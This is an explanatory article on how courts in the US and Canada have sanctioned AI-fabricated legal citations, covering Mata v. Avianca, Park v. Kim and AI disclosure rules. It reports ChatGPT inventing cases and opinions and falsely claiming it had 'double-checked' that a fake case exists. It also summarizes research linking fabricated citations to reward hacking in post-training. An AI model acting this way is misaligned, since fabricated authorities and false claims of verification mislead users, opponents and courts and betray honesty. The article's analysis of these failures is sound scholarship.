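# Courts as accidental overseers of generative AI: sanctions and rules on fabricated citations

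## How a false citation reaches a court and who should catch it

Since 2023, courts in the United States and several other countries have received documents that cite decisions no court ever made. Typically, a chatbot produced the citation and a lawyer, or a person without one, copied it into a filing. A few judges have made the same mistake in their own orders. Lawyers call false content that a language model presents as fact a hallucination. In court it takes two main forms. A fabricated citation cites a decision or quotes a passage that does not exist. A misrepresented authority is a real decision cited for something it does not say. By June 2026, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

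Judges have responded with fines, new filing rules and referrals for professional discipline, mostly using powers that are decades older than generative AI.

### What a citation is for, and how to read one

In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, much of the law exists only in judges' earlier decisions. A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, and a ruling from another court may still persuade a judge. So a lawyer seeking a particular ruling looks for an earlier case in which a judge ruled that way.

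The highest courts reason in the same way. In *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could make a dishonest litigant pay the other side's legal fees, which American courts ordinarily do not allow. The justices relied on one older case that recognized an exception for bad faith, another about fraud on a court, and a third about a party who obstructed a court's orders. If one of those cases had been imaginary, the decision would have lost part of its justification.

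A citation is the address of such a decision. Here is a real one:

> *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610 (2d Cir. 2024)

In the citation *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610 (2d Cir. 2024), Park and Kim are the parties. "F.4th" is the fourth series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts. The decision starts on page 610 of volume 91. The parentheses contain the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in New York, and the year. Typing "91 F.4th 610" into Westlaw or Lexis, the two big commercial databases, or into a free one such as CourtListener, should bring up the case. Midpage, another online case library, lists the same details in its entry *Park v. Kim* (2024).

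The citation *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), has every part in the right place, but the case does not exist. ChatGPT invented it for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that ended in the first widely known sanction (a penalty for misconduct in a case) over AI-fabricated citations. A reader can't tell from the citation's form that it is fake and has to look it up.

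A hasty search by case name can mislead because, as the UNC Law Library points out, there is a real and unrelated *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* from 2008. The name has to match the volume and page. A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication for some courts than for others, because databases do not hold every unpublished state decision. For a few days in June 2023, Westlaw and Lexis also carried the text of the fake opinion, because the judge in *Mata* had attached it to his order as an exhibit. Both databases added links to the text, which led to other fake cases, but they soon replaced the text with an image.

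A lookup also proves only that a decision exists. To catch a misrepresented authority, somebody has to read it.

### Why language models invent citations

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by producing likely continuations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why this produces confident falsehoods. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

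The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to the text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid sentence with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. They imagine a test set, half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. The rate at which the model writes errors then has a floor:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

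Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and it is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. So when the model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it must often write false ones. This happens especially with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

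Kalai and colleagues use birthdays and dissertation titles as examples, and a citation is a similar kind of fact. No one could work out from the dispute between Park and Kim that the decision is at volume 91, page 610. But the citation format is regular and appears in legal text millions of times, so a model can learn what a citation looks like far more easily than which citations are real.

A model could still avoid the error by answering "I don't know", and the second half of the argument explains why it seldom does. Developers refine a pretrained model in a second stage, post-training, and measure progress on benchmarks that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Under that scoring, a model that always guesses will outrank an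 otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks rescored so that they no longer penalize expressions of uncertainty.

Other researchers put more weight on human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible invention earns more reward than admitting ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, but also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof matters less for courts than it may seem, because it concerns all possible inputs, and a false citation is one of the few errors that an outside check can easily catch.

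Connecting a model to a case-law database, so that it searches before it writes, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024) reports two sets of tests. In one, general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 69 to 88 percent of specific legal queries. In the other, specialist legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and counted wrong statements of law as well as invented cases.

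### Does asking for sources make it worse?

If training rewards answers that look well supported, asking a model for sources should risk producing fake ones. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any model.

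The test had 900 questions, a third of them on US federal case law and the rest on academic and medical literature. In each field, 100 questions called for well-known works, 100 called for real but rarely cited ones, and 100 had no correct answer, so any citation given for those would be false. Twelve downloadable models from three families took the test. Each family had a base model, which has had only pretraining, and versions from three successive stages of post-training. Each model answered every question four times: as a plain question, with a request for at least two citations, with a note that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly, and with a request for a longer answer that did not mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers. Software extracted the citations and checked them against databases, and another language model with web search reviewed the ones that failed.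 Naboulsi later added three models and reran the analysis.

Estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, from Naboulsi:

| Models | Plain question | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base, original 12 | 9.04% | 0.77% |
| Post-trained, original 12 | 34.18% | 73.70% |
| Base, enlarged set of 15 | 11.87% | 10.08% |
| Post-trained, enlarged set of 15 | 35.16% | 74.91% |

In the original set, asking for citations moved post-trained models 47.8 percentage points further toward fabrication than it moved base models, and 42.5 points further on the legal questions alone. Answer length does not explain this effect, because when the prompt asked only for a longer answer, post-trained models fabricated in about 45 percent of cases, about 28 points below their rate when asked for citations.

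The three original base models had low figures because they mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked, with its rate rising from 47.8 to 71.7 percent. The jump among post-trained models, the kind people use, held up in both rounds.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward causes the rise in fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Post-training raised fabrication by a large amount everywhere, which did not match Naboulsi's prediction that it would rise fastest on obscure but real works, where the incentive to fake is strongest. The rise could also come from post-trained models following instructions, because a model that complies with "cite sources" without any means of checking them will invent some. A side experiment does make the reward explanation plausible. A simple scorer that looked only at surface features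 of citations preferred the most heavily trained models' answers about 86 percent of the time, almost entirely because they cited more.

The percentages are rough. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the citations marked as fabricated were real, and the method had missed about a fifth of the true fabrications. The uncorrected analysis, run exactly as registered, gives 57.2 percent instead of 73.7 percent. The study tested fairly small models from 2024, without search tools, and no commercial chatbots, so it doesn't provide a rate for the products lawyers use in late 2026. Still, "find me cases that support this argument" is a very natural request for a lawyer to type, and requests of that kind led the models to fabricate citations.

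### From the draft to the judge

Several people handle a filing before it can affect a ruling. Whoever drafts it should find and read the cases it cites. In the early incidents, this step failed because lawyers mistook a chatbot for a legal database. One of the *Mata* lawyers testified to having assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". Gunder notes that this assumption came easily because Westlaw and Lexis had never given anyone a fictitious case. However, lawyers were citing cases they hadn't read long before chatbots. *Black's Law Dictionary* has an entry for the "headnote lawyer", who reads only the summary at the top of a decision.

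In federal civil cases, a lawyer in the case must then sign every filing, or the party must sign personally if there is no lawyer. The signer is answerable for the filing even if someone else drafted it, as happened in *Mata*.

The filing next goes to the opponent, who has the strongest reason to check its citations, because exposing a fake one discredits both the argument and the side that made it. American procedure relies heavily on opponents to do this, but no rule requires them to. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how, and a lawyer trying to limit a client's bill may answer the argument without looking up every case.

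The judge and the judge's law clerks, usually recent law graduates who do research and draft opinions, are the last to check a citation. The committee that revised the federal signing rule in 1983 described detecting violations as "part of the court's responsibility". It did not explain how a busy court should do this, and hardly anyone at the time was thinking about citations to cases that did not exist.

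### The powers courts already had

The main tool is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Good faith alone is no defense, because the 1983 revision dropped the requirement that a violation be willful. Judges may take a self-represented litigant's situation into account, but the same standard applies. State courts have their own versions, and Tennessee's *Rule 11.02* repeats the federal wording almost exactly.

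This rule clearly covers a filer who never looked up the cases. In *Park v. Kim*, the example above, a lawyer cited a decision that ChatGPT had made up. The Second Circuit wrote that the lawyer "made no inquiry, much less the reasonable inquiry required by Rule 11" (quoted in Sumer, 2024, *Rule 11 and AI*), and referred the lawyer to its grievance panel.

Enforcing Rule 11 is more awkward. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the filer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing and avoid that motion. A judge can act without waiting by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why the conduct did not break the rule. But a judge acting alone cannot use Rule 11 to make the filer pay the opponent's fees, and cannot impose a fine if the parties settled before the judge issued the order. Any penalty must be no harsher than is needed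 to deter such conduct.

For such reasons, Gunder predicted in 2024 that courts would generally be unable to use Rule 11 against lawyers who were merely negligent. This was too pessimistic about sanctions as a whole, since courts have kept imposing them under one power or another, but it was right that carelessness alone is an uncertain basis. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, observe that penalties have tended to follow numerous or serious errors, or evasive answers afterward, and that the judge in *United States v. Cohen* imposed none after finding no bad faith. Rule-makers have so far not changed Rule 11. The December 2025 amendments to the civil rules changed Rules 16 and 26 and added Rule 16.1, according to *Amendments to Federal Rules* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina.

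Courts also have an inherent power, separate from the written rules, to punish misconduct before them. The leading case is again *Chambers v. NASCO*. Chambers agreed to sell a Louisiana television station for $18 million, changed his mind, moved the station's land into a family trust to keep it from the court, and then filed a series of meritless motions. Rule 11 covers only papers filed with a court, so it did not apply to most of this conduct. The trial judge instead used inherent power to order Chambers to pay $996,644.65, all of the buyer's remaining legal costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. A court can even dismiss a lawsuit under this power, but it can shift fees only for bad faith or something close to it, and it should ordinarily use the written rules where those are adequate. In an AI case, the power is useful against misconduct surrounding the filing,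 such as a false story about where a citation came from.

State disciplinary bodies also enforce lawyers' professional duties, and a lawyer who breaches them can lose their license. Restrepo and colleagues review the American Bar Association's model rules. Competence includes keeping up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", diligence means checking each citation, and senior lawyers must supervise those who work for them. The duty of candor toward the court forbids *knowingly* making a false statement. A lawyer who unknowingly files a fake case therefore fails the duty of competence, but breaches candor only by standing by the case after learning, or being put on strong notice, that it is fake. None of these duties binds people who represent themselves.

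### Oversight by accident

Courts can use all these powers against whoever signed the filing, the signer's firm and sometimes the client, but the company that built the model is usually not a party to the case. Restrepo and colleagues find no settled doctrine that would make a developer liable for false legal research, although a New York court has let product-liability claims over algorithmic design proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. If Kalai and colleagues are right that the remedy is to change how developers score their models, fining a lawyer encourages that change only indirectly, by making customers wary of the product.

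Courts also see only the fabricated citations that surface in a case. One in a letter of advice or a settlement demand may never come before a judge, and one in a filing goes unnoticed if nobody looks it up. The UNC Law Library says its own tallies include only the instances in which someone got caught and a court then reported it.

Oversight of false citations can be split into five functions, and one can work while another fails. The first is a duty, which Rule 11 and the professional rules supply. The second is detection, which in practice depends on an opponent or a clerk with a database. Third, someone must find the facts: whether the case exists, who put it in the filing, and what that person knew. Fourth, a breach should have a consequence, such as a warning, a fine or removal from the case. Fifth, there should be a public record from which other lawyers and courts can learn. Rule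 11 helps create that record by requiring an order imposing a sanction to describe the conduct and explain the basis for the penalty. Westlaw has also added a heading for lawyers' use of artificial intelligence to its century-old index of American case law, and the heading held 54 entries by June 2026.

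## Mata v. Avianca: the first widely known sanction

In August 2019, an Avianca employee pushed a metal snack cart into Roberto Mata's left knee on a flight from San Salvador to New York. The fake cases in his lawsuit against the airline concerned whether he had sued too late.

The Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for injuries on international flights, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers first sued in July 2020, well within the limit. But Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which under American law automatically freezes lawsuits against the company. The two sides later agreed to drop that suit, and Mata's lawyers filed a new one in February 2022, after Avianca had come out of bankruptcy. Avianca moved it to federal court in Manhattan and in January 2023 asked the judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss it as filed too late.

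Mata's side responded that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied instead. They also argued that the bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the treaty's two-year clock. Real support for the tolling argument was scarce. Another New York federal judge had rejected it in *Ireland v. AMR Corp.* (2014), according to Midpage's summary.

### How the cases got into the brief

Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced for about thirty years, mainly on injury and workers' compensation claims in New York's state system, and could not appear in this federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed what Schwartz wrote. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had no Westlaw or Lexis account. It used a cheaper database called Fastcase, but a billing error had cut off most of the firm's access to federal cases, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger,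 2023), filed by the lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his children and the press, and tried it instead.

Judge Castel later reconstructed the conversation from a printout. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had tolled the deadline, and it answered with general statements but no cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that "the chatbot complied by making them up". In a later experiment, Naboulsi found that asking for citations had the same effect.

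LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), the ten-page brief that resulted, reached the court on March 1, 2023. Seven of the decisions it cited did not exist as cited. The most useful of these was *Varghese*, with a long quotation in which a federal appeals court supposedly agreed that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Castel found that only one of the real decisions, and part of another, supported the point LoDuca had cited it for. LoDuca had read none of the decisions in the brief. He checked the draft for flow and grammar and signed it under penalty of perjury.

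### Two weeks to detect, ten more to admit

Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15, fourteen days later, telling the court that they could not find most of the cases and listing seven by name. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), pieces together the docket and quotes their account of the search. They had looked for *Varghese* by name, by citation and by the words of the quotation, and found nothing like it. The brief also cited a *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. They found a real case by that name, but it was a 1996 Supreme Court decision on a different question. The lawyers thus exposed the error through ordinary legal research, at a point when they had to answer the brief anyway.

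Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the citations. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed that ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. The court then ran its own search, which also failed, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. This was a simpler test than searching for the cases, since anyone who has read a case can usually produce a copy.

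LoDuca got an extra week by telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz found two of the nine decisions on Fastcase and went back to ChatGPT for the others. *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes one of his requests, "Can you show me the courts opinion in Varghese". ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and made up an opinion.

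On April 25 LoDuca filed eight documents, six of them invented, with a sworn statement that an unnamed "online database" might not have supplied the full opinions. He said he could not find the ninth, *Zicherman*. Willison noticed that five of the attachments were screenshots showing a button from the ChatGPT screen.

At this length, the invented opinions became incoherent. *Varghese* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over a man's death, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and stops without a conclusion. Another opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. The day after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that the docket numbers on two of the opinions belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the court had not issued it.

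On May 4 the judge ordered LoDuca to show cause why he should not face sanctions, calling the situation "an unprecedented circumstance". Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023), filed on May 25, contained the first admission that the cases came from ChatGPT. It came 85 days after the brief and ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers had pointed out the problem.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

Schwartz attached screenshots to the affidavit that showed him asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the other cases it had given him were fake. ChatGPT apologized for the confusion, said that "upon double-checking" it had found that *Varghese* "does indeed exist", and added that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

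As Willison points out, ChatGPT could not double-check anything. It did not look up *Varghese* in a case database, either when it produced the citation or when Schwartz asked about it. Both times it wrote a plausible continuation of the conversation, and in the human writing it learned from, people who are asked whether they are sure very often reply that they have checked. The "yes" was therefore almost worthless as evidence, because it came from the same model with the same lack of information and so was not an independent check. A chatbot connected to a legal database could have run a real check, but the evidence would have come from the database.

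The chatbot's answer named two places where a search would have shown whether the cases were real. Schwartz also knew of free websites where anyone can look up a case by its citation and read it. He testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and "couldn't find it". The search failed because the case did not exist, but he trusted the chatbot anyway.

The record doesn't establish that Schwartz asked ChatGPT for confirmation before filing, as in the popular story of a careful but naive lawyer. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the two filings and that ChatGPT's answer had misled him. In a June declaration, he placed the same exchange after the May 4 order, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and said that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted these "shifting and contradictory explanations" against him.

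### Why the judge found bad faith

The hearing on June 8 lasted nearly two hours, in front of about 70 people. According to Weiser and Schweber (2023) in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, Schwartz told the judge "I continued to be duped by ChatGPT", and the judge read out part of a fake opinion and asked whether everyone could agree that it was "legal gibberish".

Schwartz's ignorance of the technology mattered because the judge was considering sanctions on his own initiative. In the federal courts of New York, that requires a finding of subjective bad faith, which concerns the lawyer's actual state of mind. If Avianca had requested sanctions under Rule 11 and the lawyers had not withdrawn the brief in time, the judge would have needed to find only that their conduct was objectively unreasonable. Maulsby and colleagues argued that bad faith meant knowing the cases were false and intending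 to defraud the court. They wrote that Schwartz had not known this, and that any lawyer would expect such a fraud to be discovered quickly. They also argued that ChatGPT's warning that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information" could describe almost any web search.

This defense was serious and probably would have worked for Schwartz if the matter had ended in March. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable", and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. He saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". He faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty to check what they filed, and then standing by the fake cases.

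Judge Castel used the doctrine of conscious avoidance to find that Schwartz had acted in bad faith and not just carelessly. Under that doctrine, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, counts as knowing it. By April 25, Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, understood that the court could not find the cases either, and had himself failed to find *Zicherman*. He had also sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that it was his research.

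The judge was stricter about LoDuca's first filing. He wrote that an inadequate inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing the brief after no inquiry at all was bad faith, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz had little experience with federal law. LoDuca then signed the April affidavit, also without any inquiry, and lied about the vacation. On this reasoning, a lawyer who never looks at the cases can be sanctioned for signing the brief, whatever happens afterward.

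### The penalty, and what happened to Mata

On June 22, 113 days after the brief, the judge fined LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm a combined $5,000, payable to the court. He kept the fine low partly because the lawyers had clean records, had not acted for money, and had already suffered from the publicity. He also believed their remorse, and he considered that the firm had arranged training and that Avianca had not asked for its legal costs. Later courts have imposed fines well above $5,000.

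The sanction also required the lawyers to send letters to Mata, enclosing the ruling and the hearing transcript, and to every real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, enclosing that opinion as well. Castel did not order them to apologize, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". They apologized anyway, to Mata and seven judges, according to Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

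The letters reflected Castel's wider view of the damage, which included the opponent's wasted money, the court's wasted time, the harm to judges whose names appear on fake opinions, and the risk that a future litigant would defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it was real. Fake cases are also hard to remove once they circulate. The lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and the firm mistakenly listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, which they quickly corrected.

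Mata lost his case in a separate ruling on the same day. The judge held that the treaty's two-year limit applied, that a bankruptcy could not pause it, and that it had run out in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fake cases therefore did not cause him to lose a claim that was otherwise in time. But his lawyers filed ten pages of argument based largely on cases that did not exist, when an honest search would have shown them how weak his position was.

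### Park v. Kim: an appeals court states the duty

The ruling in *Mata* came from a single trial judge and did not bind other courts. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from that judge's court, issued the first prominent appellate statement in *Park v. Kim* on January 30, 2024. Minhye Park's lawyer, Jae Lee, had filed a reply brief in September 2023, eleven weeks after the *Mata* sanctions. It cited only two court decisions, and ChatGPT had invented one of them.

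This time the judges found the problem themselves, but it took longer. In November, ten weeks after the filing, they ordered Lee to produce the case. Nine days later she replied that she could not, and explained that she had used ChatGPT after searching unsuccessfully for a supporting case. She added that ChatGPT had been reliable before, for example in finding sources for an antique furniture key.

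Lee suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology. The judges acknowledged that other courts were starting to adopt rules on AI, but thought that no licensed lawyer needed such a rule to know that filings must be accurate. Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. This duty covers misrepresented authorities as well as fabricated ones. The Southern District of New York, Castel's court, has since cited *Park v. Kim* in its published AI instructions for filers.

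The judges referred Lee to the grievance panel and ordered her to give Park a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary. They did not fine Lee or decide whether she had acted in bad faith. Park lost the appeal for an unrelated reason, her repeated refusal to obey orders to hand over evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* lists Barrington Parker as one of the three judges. He was also the supposed author of *Miller v. United Airlines*, one of the six opinions that ChatGPT wrote for Schwartz.

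### The expectation that publicity would be enough

In mid-2023 it was reasonable to expect that the embarrassment of *Mata* would largely solve the problem. The legal ethics scholar Stephen Gillers told Weiser and Schweber that the worldwide coverage had "an unintended silver lining in the form of deterrence". Willison doubted that anyone reads warnings on a website, but thought people respond to stories and hoped this one would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". Maulsby and colleagues similarly argued in court that a sanction would add nothing because their clients were already "the poster children for the perils of dabbling with new technology".

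In *Just Words*, a column for a federal bar association in upstate New York, Langan (2023) called Schwartz the first lawyer to submit AI-fabricated citations in federal court, "or at least the first to get caught". After *Park v. Kim*, a New York State Bar Association newsletter (2024) carried the comment "I thought we learned our lesson the first time", followed by "Apparently not."

One repeat case proves little about deterrence, since nobody can count the lawyers who read about Schwartz and then checked their citations. But Lee practiced in the same state as Schwartz and filed her brief the same summer. By May 2025, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison was calling his earlier prediction naive.

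## Rules on disclosing AI use: Canada and the United States

Some judges did not wait to see whether the embarrassment of *Mata* would be enough. On May 30, 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on the case, a federal judge in Texas began requiring a certificate about AI from everyone who appeared before him. Within a month, courts in Manitoba and Yukon had told filers to state how they used AI, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) recount in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*

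Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI. The hope is that judges and opponents will check a brief's citations more closely if they know a chatbot helped write it. Canada's Federal Court is a good place to see whether this works, because it has applied such a rule nationwide since December 2023 and its judges have reported how many filers complied.

### What the Federal Court requires

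Canada's Federal Court is a national trial court, and most of its cases are challenges to immigration decisions. Its first notice on AI, dated December 20, 2023, required anyone who used AI to create new content for a court document to declare this in the document's first paragraph. According to Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024), one sentence was enough, such as "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document".

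Lawyers had doubts about the Federal Court's disclosure requirement from the start. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools*, the Canadian Bar Association urged a wider and longer consultation, and the chief justice's office replied that the notice reflected two years of work by the court's technology committee. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Sookman saw no convincing reason to require a declaration when a human had properly verified the content.

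The Federal Court revised the notice on May 7, 2024, mainly to clarify when filers must make the declaration, as Deeth Williams Wall's *Humans Update Federal Court Practice Notice Regarding Use of AI* explains. The new version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires a declaration when the role of AI "resembles that of a co-author". Filers must identify the paragraphs that contain AI-generated content, unless AI generated the whole document. No declaration is required from someone who asks a chatbot to criticize a draft and then revises it by hand, or from someone who uses voice recognition or other software that only follows preset instructions. A lawyer who takes over a case must try to find out whether the earlier documents contain AI content.

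Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the technology committee, offered filers a simpler test in a video. They should ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case is real (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). Diner said a declaration would put the court and the other side on notice, and that he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

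The court also wanted the same rule for everyone. Lawyers already have duties as officers of the court and self-represented litigants do not, but the court thought it would be unfair to impose new AI duties only on those representing themselves.

Under the revised notice, a declaration will not, in itself, count against the filer. The court only "urges" filers to verify what AI wrote and does not require them to certify that anyone checked the citations. A filer could therefore put a correct declaration at the top of a brief full of invented cases.

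### Three or four declarations in a year

By November 2024, the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. "We know that more than two have used artificial intelligence," Diner said in the video. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later said there were "only three or four" declarations in 2024 out of almost 28,000 filings, according to CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. He said people might not be using AI to draft, might not know about the rule, or might be deliberately ignoring it.

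The number barely changed afterward. In May 2025 it was four or five, according to the CBA's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). That October, Crampton said very few lawyers had made a declaration, but gave no new count.

Four declarations in 28,000 filings is one in 7,000. The rate per document is probably lower. "Filings" seems to mean new cases, since CBA National reports more than 24,000 immigration filings in 2024, about the number of cases Diner expected. A single case can produce several documents, and each one with AI-generated content needs its own declaration.

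Nobody measured how common AI-generated content was, so the number of people who should have made a declaration is unknown. The table gives the compliance rate for several possible levels of AI-generated content, assuming that four filers complied.

| Cases with AI-generated content | Cases needing a declaration | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 | 14% |
| 1% | 280 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2,800 | 0.14% |
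| 50% | 14,000 | 0.03% |

The last row is roughly what a show of hands would suggest. More than half of the people at an immigration law meeting in 2025 said they used AI, and Crampton described similar scenes at conferences. That estimate is too high here, because some lawyers may use AI only for emails or summaries and never put its text in a filing. But the conclusion does not depend on the last row. Even 50% compliance would mean that AI-generated content appeared in only about one case in 3,500, which is very hard to believe for 2024. The judges' counts are informal and may have missed some declarations, but ten times as many would still be only 40.

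So Crampton's first explanation, that people were not using AI, can't account for much. The figure does not help to choose between the other two. CBA National guessed that hardly anyone had read the notice, and some who did may have misunderstood it. A lawyer who got a list of cases from a chatbot and then looked up each one could honestly think there was nothing to declare.

The figure also does not measure how many citations were false, since an undeclared filing can be entirely accurate. The notice may have led some people to check their work more carefully or write without AI, and the figure would not capture such benefits.

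### The first penalties

In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration case, a family's lawyer became the first to pay personally for undisclosed AI use in the Federal Court. The court could not find several of the authorities he cited and asked for copies. He admitted using AI only after four directions from the court. Reingold and Burns (2025), in *AI in Canada*, report that Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration lawyers, had invented two cases and misrepresented a real one.

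In June 2025, Associate Judge Catharine Moore (2025), in *Order and Reasons*, ordered the lawyer to pay 100 Canadian dollars. She did not object to his using AI, but wrote that the "real issue" was that he had not declared it. She kept the sum small because he had apologized and had not charged his clients, and because the money would go to the government, whose behavior she criticized. The government's lawyers had stayed silent through all four directions. Moore thought they should have told the court about the fake cases if they had noticed them.

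The declaration was meant to help people find fake cases, but in *Hussein* the court found them without it, by trying to look them up. The missing declaration mattered only later, when the court cited it as a reason for the penalty. The opposing lawyers, who Diner had hoped would do most of the checking, reported nothing.

Four days before Moore's decision, the court had warned in its practice guidelines that failing to declare AI use could lead to contempt proceedings or an award of costs. In July, Justice Simon Fothergill removed a self-represented litigant's documents from a case because they relied partly on a fake decision, and ordered the litigant to pay $500, according to *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute over AI hallucination* (Schofield, 2025). That was five times what the lawyer in *Hussein* had to pay.

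Crampton, who was about to retire, repeated the warning in October. In an interview with Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, he called the $100 order "a signal" and said the court could not have people "thumbing their noses at our practice directions". In March 2026, the court imposed a heavier penalty on a national Indigenous fisheries organization and its in-house lawyer, who had relied on hallucinated case law. According to Singh (2026), in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*, they had to pay solicitor-client costs, which cover more of an opponent's legal bill than an ordinary award.

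In all three cases, the penalty came after someone found a fake citation. A filer whose citations are real therefore runs little risk by saying nothing about AI.

### Four kinds of American order

The United States has no single rule like this for its federal courts. Individual judges have written their own standing orders, which are general instructions for the cases before them. In most of the early orders, judges ask for a certification, a disclosure or both, while in others they ban AI or only remind filers of their existing duties.

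The Texas order of May 2023, by Judge Brantley Starr, required every lawyer or self-represented litigant to certify at the start of a case either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings, or that a human would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr would strike the filings of anyone who did not provide the certificate. Because the certificate covered the whole case, people were making a promise about documents they had not yet written.

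Nine days later, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of the Northern District of Illinois ordered parties who used generative AI for research or drafting to name the tool and explain how they used it. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania combined the two approaches, requiring filers to disclose whether they had used any kind of AI "in any way" and to certify that every citation was accurate. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, which handles a lot of confidential business information, required filers to identify the passages AI had drafted and to certify that the program had not leaked any confidential information.

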